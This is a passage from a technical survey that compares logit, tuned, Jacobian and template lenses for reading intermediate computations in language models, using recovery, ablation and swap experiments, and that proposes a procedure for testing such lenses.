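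On single-token words, the template lens performed about as well as the Jacobian lens. But in early layers it sometimes showed the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, much as the tuned lens does. The formula for correlated context would predict this, but the effects of context and non-Gaussian inputs were not measured separately.

The shortcut differs from the average derivative because it is fitted to variation that occurs naturally in text, not because it is a regression. A researcher could instead add independent Gaussian noise to $h$ in the running model and regress the output on the noise. The noise is unrelated to the context, and Stein's lemma applies to it whatever the distribution of the hidden states, so the slope equals the average derivative with respect to $h$ at the perturbed states. In the copying example, the slope would be zero. Larger noise would also reveal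 the switch that derivatives miss, because some perturbed inputs would land on the steep part of the function.

### What survives the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues also argue that an average of Jacobians need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it. For example, if the Jacobian is a 90-degree rotation to the left in half of all contexts and to the right in the other half, each rotation preserves the length of every vector, but their average is the zero matrix. In four open language models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the largest singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it amplifies its main directions, differed clearly from those of Jacobians on individual inputs.

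Their theory describes which directions the average keeps. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the strength of the lens's response is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average size of the response to a small push along $v$. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ measures how consistent the response is across later positions, and the context coherence $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across texts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1. If pushing along $v$ raises the score of "red" by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the magnitude is 2 but the context coherence is 0, so $v$ doesn't appear in the lens. A regression map would generally miss this effect too, unless $h$ also indicates the kind of context.

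Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small two-layer transformers trained to predict sequences with three hidden variables, varying one factor at a time. When they changed how long each variable persisted, the lens ranked the three by magnitude, as predicted. When they changed how fast the variables rotated from one position to the next, the lens ranked them correctly for every trained model at one layer and for all but one at the other. Results for context coherence were noisier, and the transformers responded to the least consistent variable much more uniformly across contexts than the theory implied. Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only toy models with easily learned tasks. Their formula also starts at the next position, so it leaves out the effect of a hidden state on its own position's output.

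That omission may matter. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for every pair of positions in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many were pairs with $t' = t$ or close to it. Others involved a few positions that affected many later ones, or that many earlier ones affected. They then built lenses from selected pairs and scored them by how many combinations of layer and position showed a known intermediate concept among the top ten words:

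| Pairs of positions in the average | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Same position only | 17.1 |
| All except same position | 15.0 |

Same-position pairs alone do nearly as well as the full average, so a same-position regression is a reasonable counterpart to the lens. The gain from keeping the largest 20% suggests that a plain average includes a lot of noise. These results come from one model and lenses fitted on 200 examples, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

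### An earlier map made from derivatives

Researchers had used average derivatives as linear maps before the Jacobian lens. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as the one between a musician and an instrument. For each relation, they took the hidden state $s$ at the end of the subject's name and the final hidden state $F(s)$ from which the model predicts the answer. They averaged the Jacobian and the matching constant over eight examples:

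$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\left[F(s) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\,s\right], \qquad F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, this map matched the model's top prediction more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. It also did better than a linear regression fitted on eight examples. That comparison mostly reflects data efficiency, because eight examples can determine a regression slope along at most eight directions, whereas a single Jacobian describes the response along all 4,096. The comparison doesn't show that regression would still do worse with enough data.

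The factor $\beta$ is more relevant to the disagreement between the two slopes. Hernandez and colleagues found that $W$ underestimated how much the output changes from one subject to another, so they multiplied it by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1. They think the likely cause is normalization, which stops changes in the input's scale from reaching the output. No such correction would be needed under the conditions of Stein's lemma, so the need for $\beta$ is direct evidence that local derivatives can understate the larger changes that regression fits.

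An underestimate by the same factor in every direction would not change the Jacobian lens's output. The lens adds no constant term, so the final normalization removes any overall factor. The ranking of words would still change if the underestimate were worse in some directions than in others.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found equally large differences between relations in OLMo-3-7B. The map matched the model 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but only 7.5% for a person's father. They then built a version of the Jacobian lens from the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filling in entities of the same type as the subject. The higher this lens ranked the model's answer, the better the relation-specific map tended to work, with a rank correlation of 0.74 across 28 relations. They concluded that the map's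 success depends largely on what the subject's hidden state already contains. They chose the map's layer and scaling using the same subjects they scored it on, so its agreement figures are somewhat optimistic.

### Replications and criticism

One independent replication of the Jacobian lens, on the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of GPT-2, clearly failed. The experimenter measured how highly each lens ranked the model's top prediction on 60 held-out prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. In early layers of the smaller model, the median rank was in the thousands with the Jacobian lens and at most 43 with the logit lens. Fitting the Jacobian lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 hardly helped.

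This test measures output agreement. Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens also does worst on that measure in Sonnet 4.5, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The replication didn't test for intermediate concepts, so it doesn't contradict their main results.

It is harder to dismiss the paper's finding that the Jacobian lens also gave lower probabilities than the logit lens to the words one to five positions ahead, even though its matrix comes mostly from effects on later positions. The gap was 8 to 9 nats in the smaller model. The missing constant may explain part of this, and refitting the lens with one would be a simple check. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the lens improved its average rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, probably because a few extreme derivatives near the start had dominated the average. The logit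 lens was still far ahead, which counts against the idea that averaged derivatives correct for changing coordinates in every transformer.

Results on larger models are more favorable. A separate replication on Qwen 3.6 27B reproduced several of the original experiments from only 25 prompts. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This is a single prompt, but it tests for an intermediate concept, which the GPT-2 replication did not.

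*R-Lens* criticizes the derivatives themselves. It attributes the Jacobian lens's noisy early readouts to errors that build up as the calculation goes backward through many layers, and it changes that calculation to limit them. For example, it treats the scale factor in each normalization step as a constant. For an activation function of the form $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1, it replaces the true derivative with $\sigma(z)$, the slope of a straight line from the origin to the point on the curve. The same substitution for $x^3$ would give $x^2$ instead of $3x^2$. Golden's frozen matrices rest on a similar substitution, though *R-Lens* leaves attention unchanged and averages over many prompts.

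The modified lens found known intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in every model tested except the smallest model of each of two types. For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the modified lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the Jacobian lens showed it at layer 14. In nearly all models, removing the modified lens's directions during a run also reduced accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions, which suggests that the improvement goes beyond producing more plausible words. If so, the Jacobian lens doesn't need exact derivatives to work, and calling a lens "derivative-based" doesn't establish that it is causal.

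A researcher comparing a regression matrix with an average Jacobian in a real model should first subtract the identity matrix from both, because it can make otherwise different matrices look similar. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* reports a cosine similarity of 0.509 between the directions from a randomly initialized model and those from the trained one. Most of that similarity came from the carried-over input, which adds an identity matrix to every Jacobian. After subtracting the identity, the similarity was 0.008. A least-squares map between nearby layers is also close to the identity, so it needs the same correction. Two lenses fitted on separate sets of 25 prompts had a similarity of 0.987, so a difference from 1 smaller than that could be sampling noise. Reading the hidden state one layer too early still gave a similarity of 0.96 with a published lens, so that mistake is easy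 to overlook.

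## How to test whether a readout shows the computation or only predicts its result

Output agreement can't distinguish a lens that shows a model's intermediate steps from one that skips to the answer. Two other kinds of test can help. In the first, researchers choose prompts that require the model to compute a known intermediate concept, one that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and check whether the lens ranks it highly. In the second, they change the hidden state along the direction that the lens assigns to a concept and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Gurnee and colleagues ran both tests on the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. The tuned lens predicted the output best at every depth but was the worst at recovering intermediate concepts.

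### Recovering known intermediates

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts. For each prompt, they chose in advance the concept to look for, always a single-token word, and the position at which to apply the lens. The examples below illustrate the six types. The arithmetic prompt is theirs, and the others come from *R-Lens*, which used similar prompts to test open models.

| Prompt set | Example | Known intermediate |
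|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Multilingual | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small |
| Association | A sentence about a woman whom strangers film while she shops | fame |
| Typo | A sentence ending in "resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | The first line of a couplet, ending in "fog" | dog |
| Order of operations | "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" | 21, then 42 |

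A lens recovers an intermediate at $k$ if the word is among its top $k$ at any layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediates it recovers. To get a single score, Gurnee and colleagues took the area under the curve of pass@k against $\log k$, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to $K$ and the word's best rank at any layer is $r$, that word contributes

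$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

With $K = 1000$, for example, ranks of 1, 10 and 100 contribute 1, 0.67 and 0.33.

The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and association and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last, and on association and poetry it recovered almost nothing. On those two sets the lens reads the hidden state at a period or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the concept. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a method biased toward the next token is unlikely to do well there.

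Individual prompts show the same problem. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward on the Mars prompt, and it gave whitespace on a poetry prompt and the next letter on a protein sequence. Some intermediates did appear, but they ranked below other words. Scoring the tuned lens again without its constant vector would show how much a fixed preference for common tokens lowers their ranks.

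The recovery score counts a hit at any layer, which gives a noisy lens many chances to score one. With 25 layers and $k = 10$, a lens can list up to 250 different words for one prompt. A word may also appear because the prompt suggests it, not because the model has computed it. For example, *R-Lens* reports "Japan" at layer 2 on the sushi prompt, which could easily be a word association. Scoring each prompt against the intermediates of other prompts in its set would give a chance level, but it wouldn't rule out associations specific to the prompt.

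The order in which intermediate values appear is harder to explain by association. On the arithmetic prompt in the table, the Jacobian lens's top-ranked token on Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues also copied activations from one run of the model into another (activation patching) and found that the same depths mattered for the computation.

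A lens can recover intermediates without giving up output agreement. Yan and colleagues measured both for several versions of the Jacobian lens on Qwen3-8B. When they left out each hidden state's effect on its own position, recovery fell by about a fifth, and the number of final layers at which the lens already gave the correct next token fell from 0.94 to 0.63. Since both fell together, a low agreement score is not a sign of a good lens.

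### A concept can be readable without being used

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the Jacobian lens to several versions of Olmo 3 7B and treats the readouts as descriptive, not as evidence that the model uses the information. An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues supports this caution. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task on eight passages whose language was obvious but never named. The language's name appeared in the Jacobian lens about equally often in all four.

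They then swapped the direction for the passage's language with the direction for another language, such as Spanish with French. This changed the answer on almost every trial when the task was to name the language or infer something from it. When asked for a famous author in the language of a Spanish passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. Because the readout was the same in each case, only the intervention showed which tasks depended on it.

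In eleven other passages, the model broke lines at about the right width, which requires keeping track of their length, but almost no numbers appeared in the lens. Numbers did appear when the prompt asked for the line's length. A step's absence from the lens therefore doesn't prove that the model skipped it, because the model may represent the step in a form that doesn't correspond to a word.

### Removing and swapping a lens's directions

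Each lens assigns a direction in the hidden state to every word. If $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for word $w$, then, ignoring normalization, the word's score is

$$u_w^\top(Ah+b) = v_w^\top h + \text{constant}, \qquad v_w = A^\top u_w$$

The constant vector $b$ doesn't affect $v_w$, so intervening along these directions tests only the matrix. In the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity, so the tuned lens's directions must behave much like the logit lens's.

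Ablation removes the hidden state's component along the intermediate's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{v_w^\top h}{\lVert v_w\rVert^2}\,v_w$$

Gurnee and colleagues removed each lens's directions and measured the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the removal. On multi-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of either other lens.

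This result favors the Jacobian lens partly by construction. The lens measures how the hidden state affects the output, so its directions should have larger effects than directions chosen in other ways. The size of the removed component could also differ between lenses. If a direction overlaps with one of the model's outlier dimensions, setting the component to zero can cause damage unrelated to the concept. Replacing the component with its average value would avoid this damage.

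A swap is more specific because it predicts a particular new answer. The researcher writes the part of $h$ that lies along the directions of two concepts $s$ and $t$ as $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$, then exchanges the two coefficients. The new hidden state is

$$h' = h + (c_s - c_t)(v_t - v_s)$$

If Mars has a coefficient of 5 and Neptune has 1, swapping the coefficients adds $4(v_{\text{Neptune}} - v_{\text{Mars}})$. Many disturbances could stop the model from answering "red", but few would make it answer "blue".

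In one example, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed its answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions with randomly chosen replacements, swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions produced the predicted answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The Jacobian lens's swaps succeeded substantially more often than those of the other two lenses in all three models.

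| Test | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the output | Best at every depth | In between through most of the network | Worst through most of the network |
| Recovery of intermediates | Worst | In between | Best on all six sets |
| Effect of ablation on multi-step facts | About half the Jacobian lens's | About half the Jacobian lens's | Largest |
| Successful swaps | Fewer | Fewer | Most |

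If the direction for "ant" already contained some of the direction for "6", a swap could succeed by inserting the answer directly, without the model using the intermediate. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by swapping the answers' directions at different depths. Swapping the intermediate worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth, which wouldn't happen if both acted through the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* describes this evidence as convincing, but also reports that on some prompts in Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. The check therefore has to be repeated for each model.

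Another experiment used directions found without any lens. For each intermediate, Gurnee and colleagues averaged hidden states over varied prompts that implied it and subtracted the average for all intermediates. They split the resulting direction into a combination of 25 Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The combination accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it alone produced the predicted answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder produced the predicted answer on 28%, and on 6% when they kept the related Jacobian lens coefficients at their original values.

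This is the strongest evidence that the lens finds directions the model uses, because the starting direction didn't come from the lens. It is another case where variance is a poor guide to importance. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction favored by averaging derivatives can hold an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance.

Interventions need controls as much as readouts do. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of the language model Minerva-7B, reports that intervening along the target's direction corrected 11 answers. Intervening along a random direction, an unrelated token's direction or the true token's direction corrected none. The intervention along the true token's direction disturbed the output as much as the one along the target's, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the difference.

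### The causal evidence for the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens with interventions in 2023, and their results support it. They checked whether the directions that influence the lens's output also influence the model's output, and whether they do so in the same way.

They started by finding the directions that matter most to the lens, with a method called causal basis extraction. The influence of a direction $v$ on a function $f$ is the average KL divergence between its outputs before and after erasing $v$:

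$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h,v))\big)\big]$$

Here $r(h,v)$ replaces the component of $h$ along $v$ with its average over the dataset. The method searches for the direction with the most influence on the lens, then for the most influential direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues ran this search on a batch of 131,072 tokens, then erased each direction from the running model at every position and measured the change in the model's output.

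At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens had a rank correlation of 0.89 with its influence on the model. No direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. However, even the directions that mattered least to the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

To test whether the effects were similar in kind, they compared how the two output distributions changed. Let $s_i$ be the change in the log probability of word $i$ in the lens's readout, and $r_i$ the change in the model's output, each minus its weighted average over the vocabulary. The weights $w_i$ are the model's original probabilities. Stimulus-response alignment is the cosine similarity

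$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_i r_i^2}}$$

Alignment is 1 if the changes are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. For each layer of Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten most influential directions and replaced the hidden state's content along them with content from a randomly chosen text, one token at a time. Alignment increased with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

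These experiments make it unlikely that the tuned lens mostly relies on information that the model ignores. The correlation of 0.89 is harder to interpret without a comparison. Erasing a direction along which hidden states hardly vary will barely affect the model or any readout, so variance alone should produce some correlation. Layer 18 is also three-quarters of the way through this model, which leaves little computation for the lens to skip. Running the same analysis on a least-squares map would show how much of the correlation is specific to the tuned lens.

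### Why the tuned lens can pass one test and fail another

A tuned lens can depend on the right information and still translate it into the wrong word. In the invented example from the beginning, the lens's matrix gave "red" 5 points. Of these, 2 came from the Mars direction and 3 from the direction for "a color is expected here". "Blue" got 3 points and "rover" got 2.

Erasing the Mars direction lowers "red" to 3 points, level with "blue", and "rover" to 0. Among these three words, the lens's probability for "red" falls from 84% to 49%. The model's probability for "red" also falls, because the model no longer has the information about which planet the question concerns. Erasing the direction changes both the lens's output and the model's, and in similar ways, so the lens does well in both of the 2023 tests.

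The same lens fails the known-intermediate test because its matrix never turns the Mars direction into the word "Mars". A swap would also fail, because changing the hidden state along the lens's direction for the word "Mars" would leave the answer at "red". That direction predicts "Mars" as the output, and in the example it doesn't include the direction the model uses to represent the planet.

The 2023 experiments measure whether a lens uses information that the model also uses, on average over ordinary text. The known-intermediate and swap tests check whether the lens labels that information correctly on prompts chosen to need an unstated step. The models also differ. Pythia 410M is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5 and may not solve many two-step questions internally, so a lens may have fewer steps to miss.

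### When the final output is the wrong standard

In some tasks the correct probabilities are known, so a researcher can score a readout without using the model's output. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* uses sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between a few unseen states and emit a symbol at each step, with fixed probabilities. The best way to predict the next symbol is to track how likely each unseen state is, given the symbols so far. This set of probabilities, called the belief state, is a known intermediate result that no single word expresses.

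The researchers gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 such processes. Linear regression recovered the belief state from the hidden states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process. Regressions on shuffled or random belief states failed. The researchers also intervened on the part of the hidden state that encoded the belief. Inserting an unrelated belief made predictions substantially worse, while patching and steering toward the correct belief left them about as good as before.

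For most combinations of model and process, the lenses' readouts from intermediate layers were closer to the true probabilities than the model's final output was. These lenses had the same form as a tuned lens, but the researchers trained them on the true probabilities, not on the model's output. The result therefore concerns what hidden states contain, and an ordinary tuned lens might not show it. Part of the improvement could also come from correcting a constant bias in the model's probabilities. Comparing the readouts with those of a lens trained the same way at the last layer would separate the effect of this correction from the effect of later layers losing information.

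The final output is not always the right target, because a lens that gave a better prediction than the final output would score lower on output agreement.

### The missing test of a least-squares map

No published study appears to have run the known-intermediate and swap tests on a plain least-squares map. Gurnee and colleagues compared three lenses, none of which was a least-squares map. *R-Lens* compared derivative-based lenses with the logit lens. Yan and colleagues tested only versions of the Jacobian lens, although their theory concerns least squares.

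The closest substitute is Gurnee and colleagues' template lens, whose directions come from a kind of regression. On the 50 two-step questions, it did slightly better than the Jacobian lens at recovering intermediates and slightly worse on swaps. On the single-token words in another set of questions, the order was reversed. Directions from regression can therefore pass a swap test. But Claude deliberately varied the topics of the passages used to fit the template lens, which should weaken correlations such as the one between Mars and red. Ordinary text isn't varied in this way, so a map fitted on it might do much worse.

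Qwen3-8B would be a convenient model for the missing experiment because Yan and colleagues have already run the six prompt sets on it. The researcher would fit every lens on the same text with the same target layer. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, so fitting on about 410,000 tokens would inflate the regression's error by about 1%.

The usual shortcut is to use only the same position as the target, which leaves out the later positions that the Jacobian lens includes. On multi-step facts, Yan and colleagues got a recovery score of 13.3 from same-position effects alone and 16.8 from effects at other positions. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* likewise attributes most of the Jacobian lens's quantitative advantage over the logit lens to later positions. The experiment should therefore fit two least-squares maps, one to the final state at the same position and one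 to the average of the current and later final states, and compare each with the matching version of the Jacobian lens.

The results would separate explanations that the existing comparisons leave mixed together:

- If the least-squares maps skip to the answer as the tuned lens does, correlations in ordinary text are enough to cause the problem.
- If they recover intermediates as well as the Jacobian lens does, the tuned lens's training on the output is the more likely cause.
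- If only the map that includes later positions does well, the Jacobian lens's advantage probably comes from the positions it covers and not from its use of derivatives.

Fifty prompts would be too few to detect a moderate difference between two lenses. If one lens recovers 10 percentage points more intermediates than the other and the two disagree on a fifth of prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points with 50 prompts and 2.5 points with 300.

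### A combined procedure

The following steps apply to a new lens and to the least-squares map it competes with.

1. Fit both on the same text and check the code. Setting the lens's matrix to the identity and its constant to zero should reproduce the logit lens exactly, a check that *J-Lens*, the failed replication on GPT-2, passed.
2. Score output agreement on held-out text against the ordered set of baselines, and read the top words. When the experimenter in *J-Lens* kept only the largest 1% of the matrix's entries, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But it gave only nine different top words across 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas.
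3. Choose prompts with known intermediates that the model answers correctly, as *R-Lens* did for its multi-step and multilingual questions. Fix the position and the expected word in advance, and measure the chance level with intermediates from other prompts.
4. Swap each intermediate for another of the same kind and count how often the model gives the answer that the new one implies. Repeat this with random directions, with unrelated words and with the answers' own directions, at several depths.

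The table gives the most likely interpretation of each pattern. "High" agreement means clearly higher than the least-squares map's. A lens can match different rows at different depths or on different kinds of prompt, so averaging across depths and prompts could hide these differences.

| Output agreement | Known intermediates | Swaps | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Missed | Fail | The lens predicts the result without showing the steps |
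| High or low | Recovered | Succeed | The lens shows steps that the model uses, and low agreement is no objection |
| High or low | Recovered | Fail | The concept is readable, but there is no evidence that the model uses it along this direction |
| High or low | Missed | Succeed | The direction matters, but other words crowd the concept out of the list |
| Low | Missed | Fail | The lens doesn't work here, or the model doesn't represent the step as a single word |
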